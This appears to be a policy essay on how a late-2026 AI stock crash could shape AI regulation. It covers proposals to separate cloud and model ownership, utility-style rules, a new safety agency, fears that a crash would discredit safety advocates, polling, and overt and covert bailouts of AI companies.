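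The comparison with banking is weaker than it looks because Glass-Steagall protected depositors from losses on their bank's other business, and AI companies don't have depositors. The argument for separation therefore rests on competition and on stopping losses from spreading between companies, which a narrower ban on cross-holdings might also achieve.

The rule is also broad enough, taken literally, to cover a bank that writes its own AI software and owns a data centre, so Congress would need a size threshold or an exemption. The International Center for Law & Economics, which is sceptical of regulation, argues that detailed rules often do more harm than good when regulators know little about a new technology. Ramzanali partly accepts that kind of caution and would leave AI models and applications under common ownership for now, because those markets are still changing and a split might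 damage useful products.

Separating the ownership of cloud companies and AI developers could help reduce severe risks if the law also gave cloud companies safety duties. A cloud company with no shares in a developer would have less reason to overlook a dangerous training run, but it would still want as many customers as possible. If new developers could rent large amounts of computing power on equal terms, regulators might have more frontier companies to watch, and the race between those companies might speed up.

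### Utility-style rules for models, clouds and chips

Ramzanali argues that AI models, cloud computing and AI chips resemble electricity or railways because other businesses need them to make products, a few companies dominate each market, and newcomers face very high costs. He cites estimates that three developers take 88% of revenue from foundation models, the general models on which other companies build applications. Three companies have 63% of cloud revenue, and Nvidia may have up to 95% of the market for AI chips.

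| Market | Rules he suggests as a starting point |
|---|---|
| Foundation models | Nondiscrimination and interoperability |
| Cloud computing | Nondiscrimination, interoperability, customer identity checks, designation as critical infrastructure and limits on foreign ownership |
| Chips | Nondiscrimination and interoperability of the software that runs on them |

Nondiscrimination means a company can't favour its own products or chosen partners over similar customers. Interoperability means customers can combine or replace products from different companies. A business could then switch between models more easily, and a developer could move its work to chips from an Nvidia rival.

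The customer identity checks come closest to addressing severe risks. Cloud companies would have to find out who was renting their machines, making it harder for a criminal group or a hostile state to train or run a dangerous model anonymously. A strict nondiscrimination rule, however, could make safety worse. A developer may want to offer its strongest cyberattack tools only to security teams it has vetted, and a rejected customer could challenge that as unfair treatment. Congress would need to add a safety exception, which a developer might then use to shut out competitors.

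Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* supports a specialised digital regulator but warns that "old utility style micromanagement" would delay AI's benefits. This criticism applies best to price controls, which require officials to judge a company's costs and what profit is fair. Ramzanali mentions price regulation as a traditional tool but leaves it off his starting list. The rules he suggests would still need officials who understand the technology, so he proposes a new agency to enforce them.

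### From a digital regulator to an AI safety agency

In the March paper, the agency would cover privacy, competition and transparency in digital markets. Ramzanali had added safety testing by 2 December, when *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) called for an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

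The idea of "regulatory debt" comes from software, where programmers who keep adding quick fixes eventually have to rebuild the whole program. Its proponents argue that the US government has done the same with technology law. In 1988, for example, Congress passed a law on the privacy of video rentals after a reporter obtained a Supreme Court nominee's rental history, and the law covers little else. Anyone who hopes to use a crash to pass AI laws could face the same problem, since a law written in response to a scandal may deal only with that scandal.

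Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the criticism to several recent attempts to control frontier AI, and see a need for more open and stable rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

Ramzanali and Lenhart also doubt that the industry can supervise itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US stockbrokers regulate their own industry. They reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They criticise a leaked draft bill from Anthropic on similar grounds. The bill would have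 overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and let developers pay the people who evaluate their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

Opponents of a new agency have two main arguments. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* warns that an agency responsible for every use of AI would regulate the whole economy and take over work that belongs to Congress and existing agencies. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, especially if established companies help write its first rules. The first argument is weaker against an agency limited to frontier developers and the largest digital markets. Capture is harder to rule out, since the companies employ many of the people who best understand frontier models. Ramzanali and Lenhart also want the agency to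 promote competition, which might make it less dependent on any one company.

Timing is also a problem. Ramzanali lists bills for a digital or privacy agency going back to 2019, some with support from both parties, but Congress hasn't created one. MacCleery (2026) reports in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that the White House told Congress in March 2026 not to set up a new AI regulator. A bill that covers safety, competition and privacy gives more groups a reason to support it, but also more companies a reason to fight it. Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that rules for just a few frontier companies "may be necessary today". In a short policy window, Congress would probably have a better chance of passing those narrower rules first.

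### Which proposals address severe risks

The table sorts the main proposals by their likely effect on severe risks from frontier models. Most of the indirect effects would depend on how Congress wrote the details.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Effect on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Agency with powers over safety testing (December 2026) | Safety, competition and privacy | Direct |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | National security | Indirect: harder to misuse rented computing power anonymously |
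| Digital regulator (March 2026) | Competition, privacy and transparency | Indirect: Congress could later give it safety duties |
| Separation of AI models from data centres | Competition and financial stability | Indirect and uncertain: more independent suppliers, but perhaps more frontier developers |
| Ban on circular equity | Financial stability | Indirect: dearer money could slow training |
| Disclosure of data-centre financing | Financial stability | Indirect: officials learn who is paying for the largest sites |
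| End of state and city subsidies | Public finance | Indirect: dearer data centres |
| Public cloud | Access for researchers | Indirect and uncertain: more safety research, but less idle computing power |
| Ban on surveillance advertising | Privacy | Indirect: Google and Meta lose revenue that pays for AI |
| Refusal of bailouts | Protection of taxpayers | Indirect: failing developers get no money or special exemptions |
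| Fraud prosecutions, public research funding, worker protections, ban on surveillance prices and wages | Justice, science, jobs and consumer protection | None |

The plans differ greatly from proposals by people concerned mainly with severe risks. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that governments track how far AI companies have automated their own research and set thresholds for when this becomes dangerous. Once a company passed a threshold, the government would push it to move resources away from the riskiest research. They also wanted to avoid a new regulatory apparatus open to misuse, so people who share Ramzanali and Lenhart's concern about safety may still oppose the agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart proposed.

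Some of the campaigners don't believe in the severe risks. Scherer titled his essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, and in his earlier Open Markets report he wrote that there was no evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was attainable or even a coherent idea. That dismissal is too quick, because a system can help with a serious cyberattack without being superintelligent, and Fist and colleagues describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. If people with Scherer's views write the law that follows a crash, they will have little reason to include tests for dangerous capabilities.

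Others in the same political camp take the danger very seriously. Casar also leads the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders. He could try to combine the two causes after a crash, but in October 2026 he was pursuing them through separate measures.

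## The argument that a crash would discredit AI safety policy

Some people who expect AI to become very powerful think a crash would reduce their influence over it. Like Remmelt, they expect the public to turn against AI companies. But they also expect legislators to stop listening to warnings about severe risks, and they consider this much more serious than he does.

Todd (2024) made this argument in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* on 9 May 2024, three months before Remmelt's first post. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and he had seen effective altruism lose one of its largest donors in the cryptocurrency crash of 2022. He thought an AI crash would make people who had loudly urged caution look like alarmists, or like people fooled by another bubble. The issue would seem less urgent, so policy would be harder to change "for some years".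 Donors would have less to give, and the resulting cuts would damage morale and start quarrels, which would bring more hostile coverage.

Todd didn't think this reaction would be rational. If AI shares halved, he might lengthen his own timelines by a couple of years, but he would barely change his view of how much money AI safety should get.

He also thought such a fall was an ordinary risk. By his count, Nvidia's shares had lost more than half their value in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Option prices in May 2024 implied annual swings of about 60%, which he converted into a 15% chance that the shares would halve within a year. A reader, Lorenzo Buonanno, got about 5% from the option's delta, which roughly measures the chance that an option will pay out. If the annual chance stayed constant and each year was independent, the chance of at least one such fall in five years would be 56% using the first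 estimate and 23% using Buonanno's. Either is high enough that a group planning a long campaign should prepare for such a fall.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who became rich through technology companies. Todd cited Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which he believed still held Meta shares. He also cited donors with stakes in Anthropic. In a crash, donors' other investments would probably fall too, so he thought they could lose half their capital. He expected a smaller funding squeeze than the one in 2023, after the cryptocurrency crash.

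Some donors hold AI shares as a "mission hedge". The shares rise if AI advances quickly, so the donors have more money when the danger is closest. If AI stalls, they have less money but also need less. This works only while share prices and danger rise and fall together. A crash caused by interest rates or bad loans could cut the donors' wealth without making AI safer.

In the comments, Greg Colbourn urged donors to sell because a person who profits from AI companies has a reason to oppose a pause. Todd shared the worry, but he estimated that a donor who sold could give up more than 90% of future returns if AI transformed the economy, and selling wouldn't protect the donor from a fall in other assets. Another reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested investments that rise when AI shares fall. Unlike a mission hedge, which gains when AI shares rise, these would suit anyone who expects a policy window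 after a crash, because the money would arrive when campaigners could use it.

The fall in shares since October 2026 has affected donors unevenly. In the week ending 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion, and a large fund of chip shares stood 42% below its summer peak, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). A donor with chip shares had therefore lost a lot of money, while an early investor in Anthropic, whose shares were above their offer price on 1 December, could eventually sell on the public market. Any cut in giving would probably hurt small groups with few reserves first, such as PauseAI.

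### Leicht's four consequences

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects AI progress to survive a burst bubble. He argues that investors have bet on futures that can't all happen. Some investments depend on a few countries running data centres for the whole world, and others depend on every country building its own, so one group will lose money even if AI succeeds. But he thinks politicians will take the losses as evidence that people had overrated AI.

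He expects four consequences:

1. Experts who told politicians to take AI seriously lose credibility. They earned their reputations by being right that AI would advance faster than most people expected, and officials keep the old memos. AI developers are the most exposed because they made the boldest predictions in public.
2. Policies that favour AI companies, such as faster permits and subsidies, lose support. Environmentalists, copyright advocates and unions who opposed them can claim vindication.
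3. Policy on catastrophic risks loses support because the case for it often depends on rapid progress.
4. Anti-AI populism becomes more attractive, since a politician can use the crash to dismiss what experts say about the technology.

Leicht thought catastrophic-risk policy was especially weak because it had no political home. The right disliked regulation, and the left distrusted Silicon Valley's claim that AI would soon transform the world. The claim about the left looks dated. By autumn 2026 Sanders and Casar were sponsoring a ban on superintelligence, so some of the left had accepted that the danger was real. They would also lose some credibility in a crash, but unlike AI developers, they could say that they never promised investors anything.

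Leicht advises experts who made aggressive predictions to keep out of sight for a while and return when interest recovers. He thinks it is too late for them to hedge, because sceptics will quote any new caution as proof that the bubble is bursting. He also advises them not to explain that they had predicted technical progress rather than share prices, even if that is true.

This advice protects reputations, but experts who follow it could miss a policy window. If they stay quiet during a slump, people who share Scherer's doubts about severe risks may draft the laws. An expert who followed Leicht's advice in public could still help legislators in private, which would give up less of that opportunity. Some campaigners have done the opposite of what Leicht suggests. In late October 2026, as AI shares fell, the podcast host Liron Shapira said in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* that "I think we're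 done with AI winters". Critics will be able to quote him if a long bust follows.

Leicht concedes that a small burst could help by separating frontier policy from the success of AI products, if serious people kept their credibility. He thinks a focus on products hides some of the largest risks, including those from models that companies use only internally.

His argument had a mild test in 2025. He reports that policymakers were already asking whether GPT-5 was a flop, and UnHerd later wrote that confidence in AI had plummeted that year after companies' pilot projects disappointed them. Garrison Lovely interviewed prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for a set of *MIT Technology Review* articles on "hype correction" and found that they were still worried, as he recounts in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Disappointment with AI products didn't stop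 California from enacting its frontier AI law that September or New York from following in December. But investors kept spending throughout, so the episode is only weak evidence about a bust.

### If an AI winter followed

An AI winter is a long slump in AI funding and interest, like those of the 1970s and late 1980s. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Todd's argument to a slump around 2030, when developers may run short of power, chips and money for larger training runs. Its author doubts a winter would be the good news some safety researchers expect. Companies founded to build AGI would keep trying, so they might reach it in 2040 instead of 2030. Safety advocates would have more time but less credibility and leverage. Critics would point to each failed prediction, and well-funded opponents of regulation would repeat the criticism.

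A delay helps only if people use it, and technical researchers might use it better than lobbyists. Researchers can study existing models if they still have funding, while lobbyists must persuade legislators to care about AI that might be 15 years away. The author still advises readers to work as though AGI could arrive by 2030, and to prepare for a slump as well.

A winter in investment could also be short. An earlier LessWrong post, *The prospect of an AI winter*, defined a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and acknowledged that transformative AI could still arrive within five years of such a fall. In that case, legislators would have stopped worrying just when they needed to pass a law.

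### What the two sides disagree about

Remmelt and Leicht expect much the same politics after a crash. Most of the groups that Leicht thinks would claim vindication are in Remmelt's coalition, and both expect people to mock predictions of very powerful AI. They disagree about whether laws motivated by that hostility would reduce severe risks. Remmelt thinks they would, by making large models harder to develop. Leicht thinks populists would disrupt a policy debate he considered broadly reasonable, and would ignore the dangers that experts worry about most.

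The midterm elections of November 2026 gave an early example of what politics hostile to the industry produces. Several states asked voters whether to delay or restrict data centres, and voters sided against the industry almost every time, according to the *Financial Times* columnist Katie Martin. In *Is the AI stock bubble finally bursting?*, Martin quotes Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, who expected some projects to move to friendlier states but thought the search for new sites could still delay them and raise costs. This partly supports Remmelt, since delays and higher costs could slow AI development. But limits on construction don't require anyone to test a model or report an incident, which is Leicht's concern. Whether the delay makes up for that depends on how long it lasts and what governments do with it.

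Todd's position is less fixed than Leicht's. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who supports a pause, told Todd he saw no reason for a crash to turn people against AI safety. Campaigners like Miller want reckless AI companies to fail, so they would see a collapse in those companies' value as a success. Todd replied that he should perhaps have been more cautious, because it is hard to predict how a message will be received. He agreed that people who had simply called for an end to AI might look better after a crash, especially if they seemed to have contributed to it or if it came from accidents they had predicted. But he thought these people would look silly too if models stopped improving or took too long to make money, because voters would ask why anyone had tried to slow down a useful and apparently harmless product.

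This makes the cause of the crash important. The table applies Todd's reasoning to several possible causes.

| Cause of the crash | Likely effect on people who warned of severe risks |
|---|---|
| Models stop improving | They look wrong about the pace of progress |
| Models improve, but customers pay too little | Critics call them wrong, although the models are still capable |
| Interest rates rise or a recession begins | Their predictions stand, but voters have other worries |
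| Investors fear regulation or public hostility | They look influential, or take the blame for investors' losses |
| An AI system causes serious harm | They look right |

The 2026 fall had several of these causes, but a halt in technical progress wasn't a prominent one. Warnings about AI had moved share prices even before the record high. Asian technology shares fell sharply in mid-September after the heads of leading AI companies urged a slowdown, according to The News International's *AI stocks crash as top lab CEOs demand emergency technology slowdown* (2026). Martin thought the election result might have triggered November's losses. By Todd's reasoning, this kind of crash is relatively favourable for campaigners, but it also makes it easy for their opponents to claim that alarmists destroyed people's savings.

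Critics already attack the motives behind the warnings. The UnHerd article asked whether predictions of doom in 2026 were a last attempt to stop the bubble from bursting. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the threat of extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. But in a September poll cited in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. A crash could change that, because people who have lost money on AI shares may decide that executives exaggerated how powerful their products were in order to sell them.

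### Climate change after 2008

Todd assumes that an economic shock can push a long-term risk out of public debate. The best-studied parallel is public concern about climate change around the 2008 financial crisis. Pew found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Gallup found that the share who thought news reports exaggerated the problem rose from 35% in 2008 to 48% in 2010. US unemployment meanwhile rose from 5% to 10%.

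Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, tested whether the recession was responsible by comparing places where unemployment rose by different amounts. They used three kinds of data:

- In internet searches, people in states where unemployment rose looked up "global warming" less often and "unemployment" more often.
- In national surveys, people in those states were less likely to believe that warming was happening and gave less support to policies against it.
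- In California, residents of counties where unemployment rose were less likely to call the environment the most important policy issue.

Because every state saw the same national news, that news can't easily explain the differences between them. Scruggs and Benegal (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *Declining public concern about climate change*, using more than 30 years of opinion data. They found that economic insecurity fit the sudden timing of the drop in concern, while partisan conflict, media coverage and the weather did not. They expected belief in climate change to recover once the job market improved.

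Later research weakened the case for a direct effect. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), in *Public opinion on climate change*, surveyed the same Americans over time, so a change in who answered could not be mistaken for a change of mind. They found little evidence that people became less likely to believe in climate change or to want action on it when their own finances or local economy worsened. They thought shifting signals from politicians were a better explanation. Earlier, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found large effects from both the economy and political leaders' positions.

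The two explanations are compatible if a recession gives politicians a reason or an excuse to oppose costly rules, and their supporters then follow them. If so, concern doesn't have to fall in every downturn. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a record fall in output, and found little decline in concern about climate change. But the British government was paying the wages of millions of workers at the time, which kept job losses far below those in a typical slump of that size.

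This research suggests that the effect of an AI crash would depend on its severity. The US studies measured the effects of unemployment, and a fall in share prices that doesn't affect jobs would probably reduce public concern much less. An economy-wide crash would do the most to crowd out concern about long-term risks. In July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, Senate leaders gave up on a climate bill that the House had passed a year earlier. The climate bill had other problems, including its cost to coal-producing states, but Congress had been able to pass banking legislation.

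The parallel is imperfect because many voters saw climate rules as a threat to jobs, whereas with AI they see the technology itself as the threat. In an October 2026 poll by Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Rising unemployment could therefore increase support for restricting AI, though mainly to protect workers.

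The finding about politicians' signals may matter more than the one about unemployment. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A crash would give politicians who already dismiss the danger a convenient argument, and their supporters would probably be the first to accept it.

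### Opinion on AI in 2026

Americans already viewed AI more negatively than positively when shares began to fall. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of random samples and found this in each. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reported that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026. In September, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

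None of these surveys tests Todd's prediction. The latest in Roser's collection, the Ipsos poll, ran from 9 to 13 October, just after the Nasdaq's record close and weeks before its correction. The poll is more useful as a baseline. It found that 57% of respondents called AI bad for society and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Ipsos could repeat the questions after a long fall in prices. If the share calling AI bad for society holds and the share seeing a high extinction risk drops sharply, people will have kept their dislike of AI but stopped believing the warnings, as both Remmelt and Leicht expect. If both hold, Todd's worry about public sentiment will look exaggerated.

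Many voters who think AI is dangerous don't treat it as a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026) notes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly. Because so few voters saw AI as urgent, a crash could not reduce their sense of urgency much. Economic worries also already competed with AI for voters' attention. In a spring survey by Chapman University, fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, below fear of a general financial collapse, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

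Legislators who were already worried kept speaking out when prices fell. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and said action couldn't wait until 2027 (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). She was responding to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that superintelligence was arriving. But Todd's argument is mainly about undecided legislators, and her statement isn't evidence about them.

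### Incidents that make risk visible

Todd and Leicht both assume that people will judge AI largely by its success in the market, but people can also judge it by serious incidents. In September 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets. People could still judge AI by that attack if OpenAI's value fell, and the fall wouldn't make another attack harder.

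After a crash, incidents like this would help some arguments for AI safety policy more than others. In the Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Fewer than half as many saw a high risk of extinction, and the parties differed more on that question (40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans). Supporters of a bill that requires security tests and incident reports can point to what existing models have done. The case for limiting training because future systems might escape human control still depends partly on a forecast, which a crash would make harder to defend.

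Visible harm may not persuade people by itself, either. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on overall public concern about climate change, while political leaders' positions had a large effect. An AI incident may have more influence because it is easier to trace to a company than a storm is to carbon emissions. But a president who calls the danger a hoax can also dismiss an incident as an ordinary hack. The prospect of a crash made Todd more cautious about hyping short-term capabilities, so that the case for AI safety wouldn't seem to depend on them. Advocates who want a bill to survive a slump could go further and start with documented incidents, since a fall in share prices can't disprove them.

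## The argument that a downturn brings rescue and deregulation

Remmelt, Todd and Leicht all expect AI companies to lose political support in a crash, but others expect governments to protect the companies. Karthik Tadepalli, for example, told Remmelt that the US government would probably prop them up. On this view, officials would decide that the country can't let its AI industry shrink, and would give it money, exempt it from rules, or both. A bust could then leave frontier developers with fewer obligations than during the boom.

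### Why a government might protect AI companies

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the argument from rivalry with China in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. Lehane (2025) wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51. He asked for a wider tax credit, grants, loans, loan guarantees and faster permits. A bust would make this argument more persuasive. If American companies stopped building while China's government kept funding its industry, officials who see AI as a race would count each cancelled data centre as ground lost to China.

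The military also wants access to frontier models. In a May letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026) urged the government to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, power and technicians. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the US government's emergency oil stockpile. His example was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was able to run an OpenAI model on national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer. In a bust, the government could get such capacity by buying failed data centres, as Ramzanali proposes doing for researchers.

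Concern about jobs and savings could also build support for a rescue. Lehane's first letter cited an OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure would add more than 5% to economic output over three years. He also said OpenAI's building plans would need about a fifth of the country's existing electricians, mechanics and similar workers. These are the company's own figures, but a legislator with a half-built data centre in the district would worry about the jobs even if the figures were too high. Because pension schemes and life insurers have lent to the industry, its supporters could present a rescue as help for ordinary savers.

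The case for deregulation assumes that a weak industry can't afford to comply with rules. When Chrysler was close to failure in 1979, its president, Lee Iacocca, told Congress that retooling for fuel-efficiency rules had cost an average of $160 million a month for two years. An AI developer could hardly make the same complaint about the frontier rules now in force, because publishing a safety protocol or reporting an incident costs very little compared with building a data centre. The argument is stronger against rules that would delay a release or limit a training run, because a delay can cost a company revenue just when its lenders are nervous. Supporters of frontier AI governance hope to win rules of this kind after a crash.

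### Would support be justified?

Casey and Posner (2015) defend bailouts in general. In *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, they conclude that the rescues of 2008 and 2009, including those of car makers, helped end the financial crisis, though they criticise the government's improvised and political choices. They would consider how much a company's failure would hurt the wider economy, as well as moral hazard, the danger that companies take more risk because they expect a rescue.

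The economist Javier Bianchi has modelled ways to reduce that danger. As the Minneapolis Fed describes his work, the best policy pairs bailouts with a tax on debt, so that companies borrow less beforehand. Under a simpler design without the tax, the government helps only when the whole financial system is in distress, and then helps every institution. That way, a company can't make its own rescue more likely by being more reckless than its competitors. This reasoning would support helping credit markets in an economy-wide crash, but not rescuing a single AI developer that couldn't sell its product.

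Others share Scherer's view that technology companies can fail more safely than banks. Albergotti (2025) argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and no technology company is too big to fail. In Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, says that most AI spending comes from a few firms rich enough to lose the money. Google and Microsoft can absorb such losses, but the indebted neoclouds can't, so their lenders would bear them.

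Opposition to a rescue also comes from both parties. Horowitz, a conservative podcast host at The Blaze, warned in November 2026 that national security must not become a blank cheque for companies that borrowed too much. On the left, *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the bank rescue crippled Barack Obama's presidency because voters thought he had sided with the bankers, and that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to rescue AI companies. Opposition this broad makes an open rescue politically risky, which gives officials a reason to help in ways voters won't notice.

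### Overt and covert bailouts

In *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, written after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, the law professor Cheryl Block (1992) defines a bailout as government assistance intended to keep a financially distressed enterprise from failing. In an overt bailout, the government openly provides money, a loan or a loan guarantee. In a covert one, it grants a special tax break, relaxes a rule or restricts foreign competition. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration put tariffs and quotas on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres. The order didn't name Harley-Davidson, but it was the only American company making such engines.

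Block also describes "prospective" bailouts, which governments arrange before any loss occurs. Her best example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It required nuclear power companies to carry $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million of government money after an accident, and capped total damages at $560 million, leaving victims to bear any losses beyond that. Industry officials had told Congress they wouldn't enter the business without such protection. AI developers could make the same demand in a slump, when investors are hard to find. A low cap on damages would weaken one of the few financial reasons they now have to test for severe risks.

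Block defines a covert bailout more narrowly than the term is now used. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply it to the energy and data-centre bill before Congress in November 2026 and to several federal agency decisions. They make a good case that these measures would shift costs from AI companies to the public. But Nvidia and the largest cloud companies were still very profitable, and Block treats help for healthy companies as ordinary subsidy. If a government gives an industry the same favours in good times, a downturn can't be the main reason for them.

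Congress promised to end bailouts when it passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. Block's *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* predicted that indirect bailouts would probably continue even if Congress abolished overt ones. She saw many during the financial crisis, and Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts* lists expanded tax credits, generous readings of tax rules and support from the Federal Reserve among her examples.

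### The tools and who controls them

| Tool | Type | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantees | Overt | Congress, or agencies with an existing programme |
| Equity stakes | Overt | Agencies with unspent funds or other leverage; Congress for new money |
| Purchase commitments | Overt, if the aim is rescue | Agencies, within their budgets |
| Defense Production Act | Overt | The president, within funds that Congress has provided |
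| Emergency central-bank lending | Overt | The Federal Reserve, with the Treasury's approval |
| Tax credits | Covert | Congress |
| Lighter accounting and disclosure rules | Covert | Mostly the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Faster permits | Covert | Agencies in part; Congress for changes to environmental statutes |
| Limits on liability | Covert | Agencies for their own rules; Congress to override state law |

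A large loan guarantee for one company usually takes an act of Congress. Lockheed, the aircraft maker, got a guarantee this way in 1971. The act was open to any qualifying company, but Congress capped the guarantees at $250 million, exactly what Lockheed wanted. Only Lockheed used the programme before Congress let it expire after two years.

By December 2026, the second Trump administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies without congressional approval, according to an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest was in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, using money it had already awarded but not paid out, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. It couldn't easily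 fund a stake this way in a company to which it owed no grants.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president use loans, grants and purchases to expand production that national defence requires. Lehane suggested using it to help manufacturers of grid equipment and suppliers of raw materials. Officials could try to stretch it to data centres, but only as far as Congress had funded it.

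The Federal Reserve could act fastest in a credit panic. Since 2010, its emergency programmes have had to be open to a broad class of borrowers, which its own rules define as at least five. It also can't design a programme to save a single company from bankruptcy. These limits would prevent it from rescuing OpenAI alone, but would still allow a programme that bought corporate bonds in general, as the Fed did in 2020, when its purchases included bonds issued by Apple.

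Democrats will therefore be able to block new guarantees and tax credits when they take control of Congress in January 2027. They will find it harder to stop the SEC from relaxing a disclosure rule or an agency from speeding up permits, because a law reversing either would need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The "backstop" dispute of November 2025

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, tested the political reaction to an overt rescue, apparently by accident. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference, she said a government guarantee could lower the cost of financing data centres and let OpenAI borrow more for each dollar its shareholders put in. A guarantee does this because lenders can collect from the government if the borrower defaults. Common Dreams reported that she replied "Exactly" when asked whether she meant a federal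 backstop for investment in chips. She also called AI almost a "national strategic asset" and mentioned competition with China.

Hours later she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks responded for the White House in a post quoted by Dataconomy (2025), writing, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would replace any that failed. On 7 November, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

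OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added, as PC Gamer reported. But in a podcast released the same day, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort". These statements are compatible, because Altman can predict a rescue without asking for one. Still, a company can benefit financially when many people expect the government to rescue it. Block cites a 1991 official report on lenders to the mortgage company Fannie Mae, who acted as if the government would repay them although it had no legal duty to.

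Credit prices give a rough indication of whether lenders expect a federal rescue of AI companies. Horowitz reports that by late November 2026, some bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave yielded close to 18%, and insuring its debt against default cost about 13% of the insured amount a year. Lenders confident of a rescue wouldn't demand such high rates. They may be more confident that the government would rescue larger companies, but they evidently didn't expect it to rescue every important borrower.

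The dispute also exposed confusion about what OpenAI had asked for. Lehane's October letter had proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The credit covers 35% of the investment, and Congress would have to approve the extension, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Business Day (2025) quoted Altman calling this "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". The Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter in which Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused the company of also seeking guarantees that could prop up its data centres. Her accusation overstates the request, since Lehane had asked for guarantees to expand manufacturing. But a tax credit on data centres would cost taxpayers money whether or not anybody defaulted, so the difference is smaller than Altman implied.

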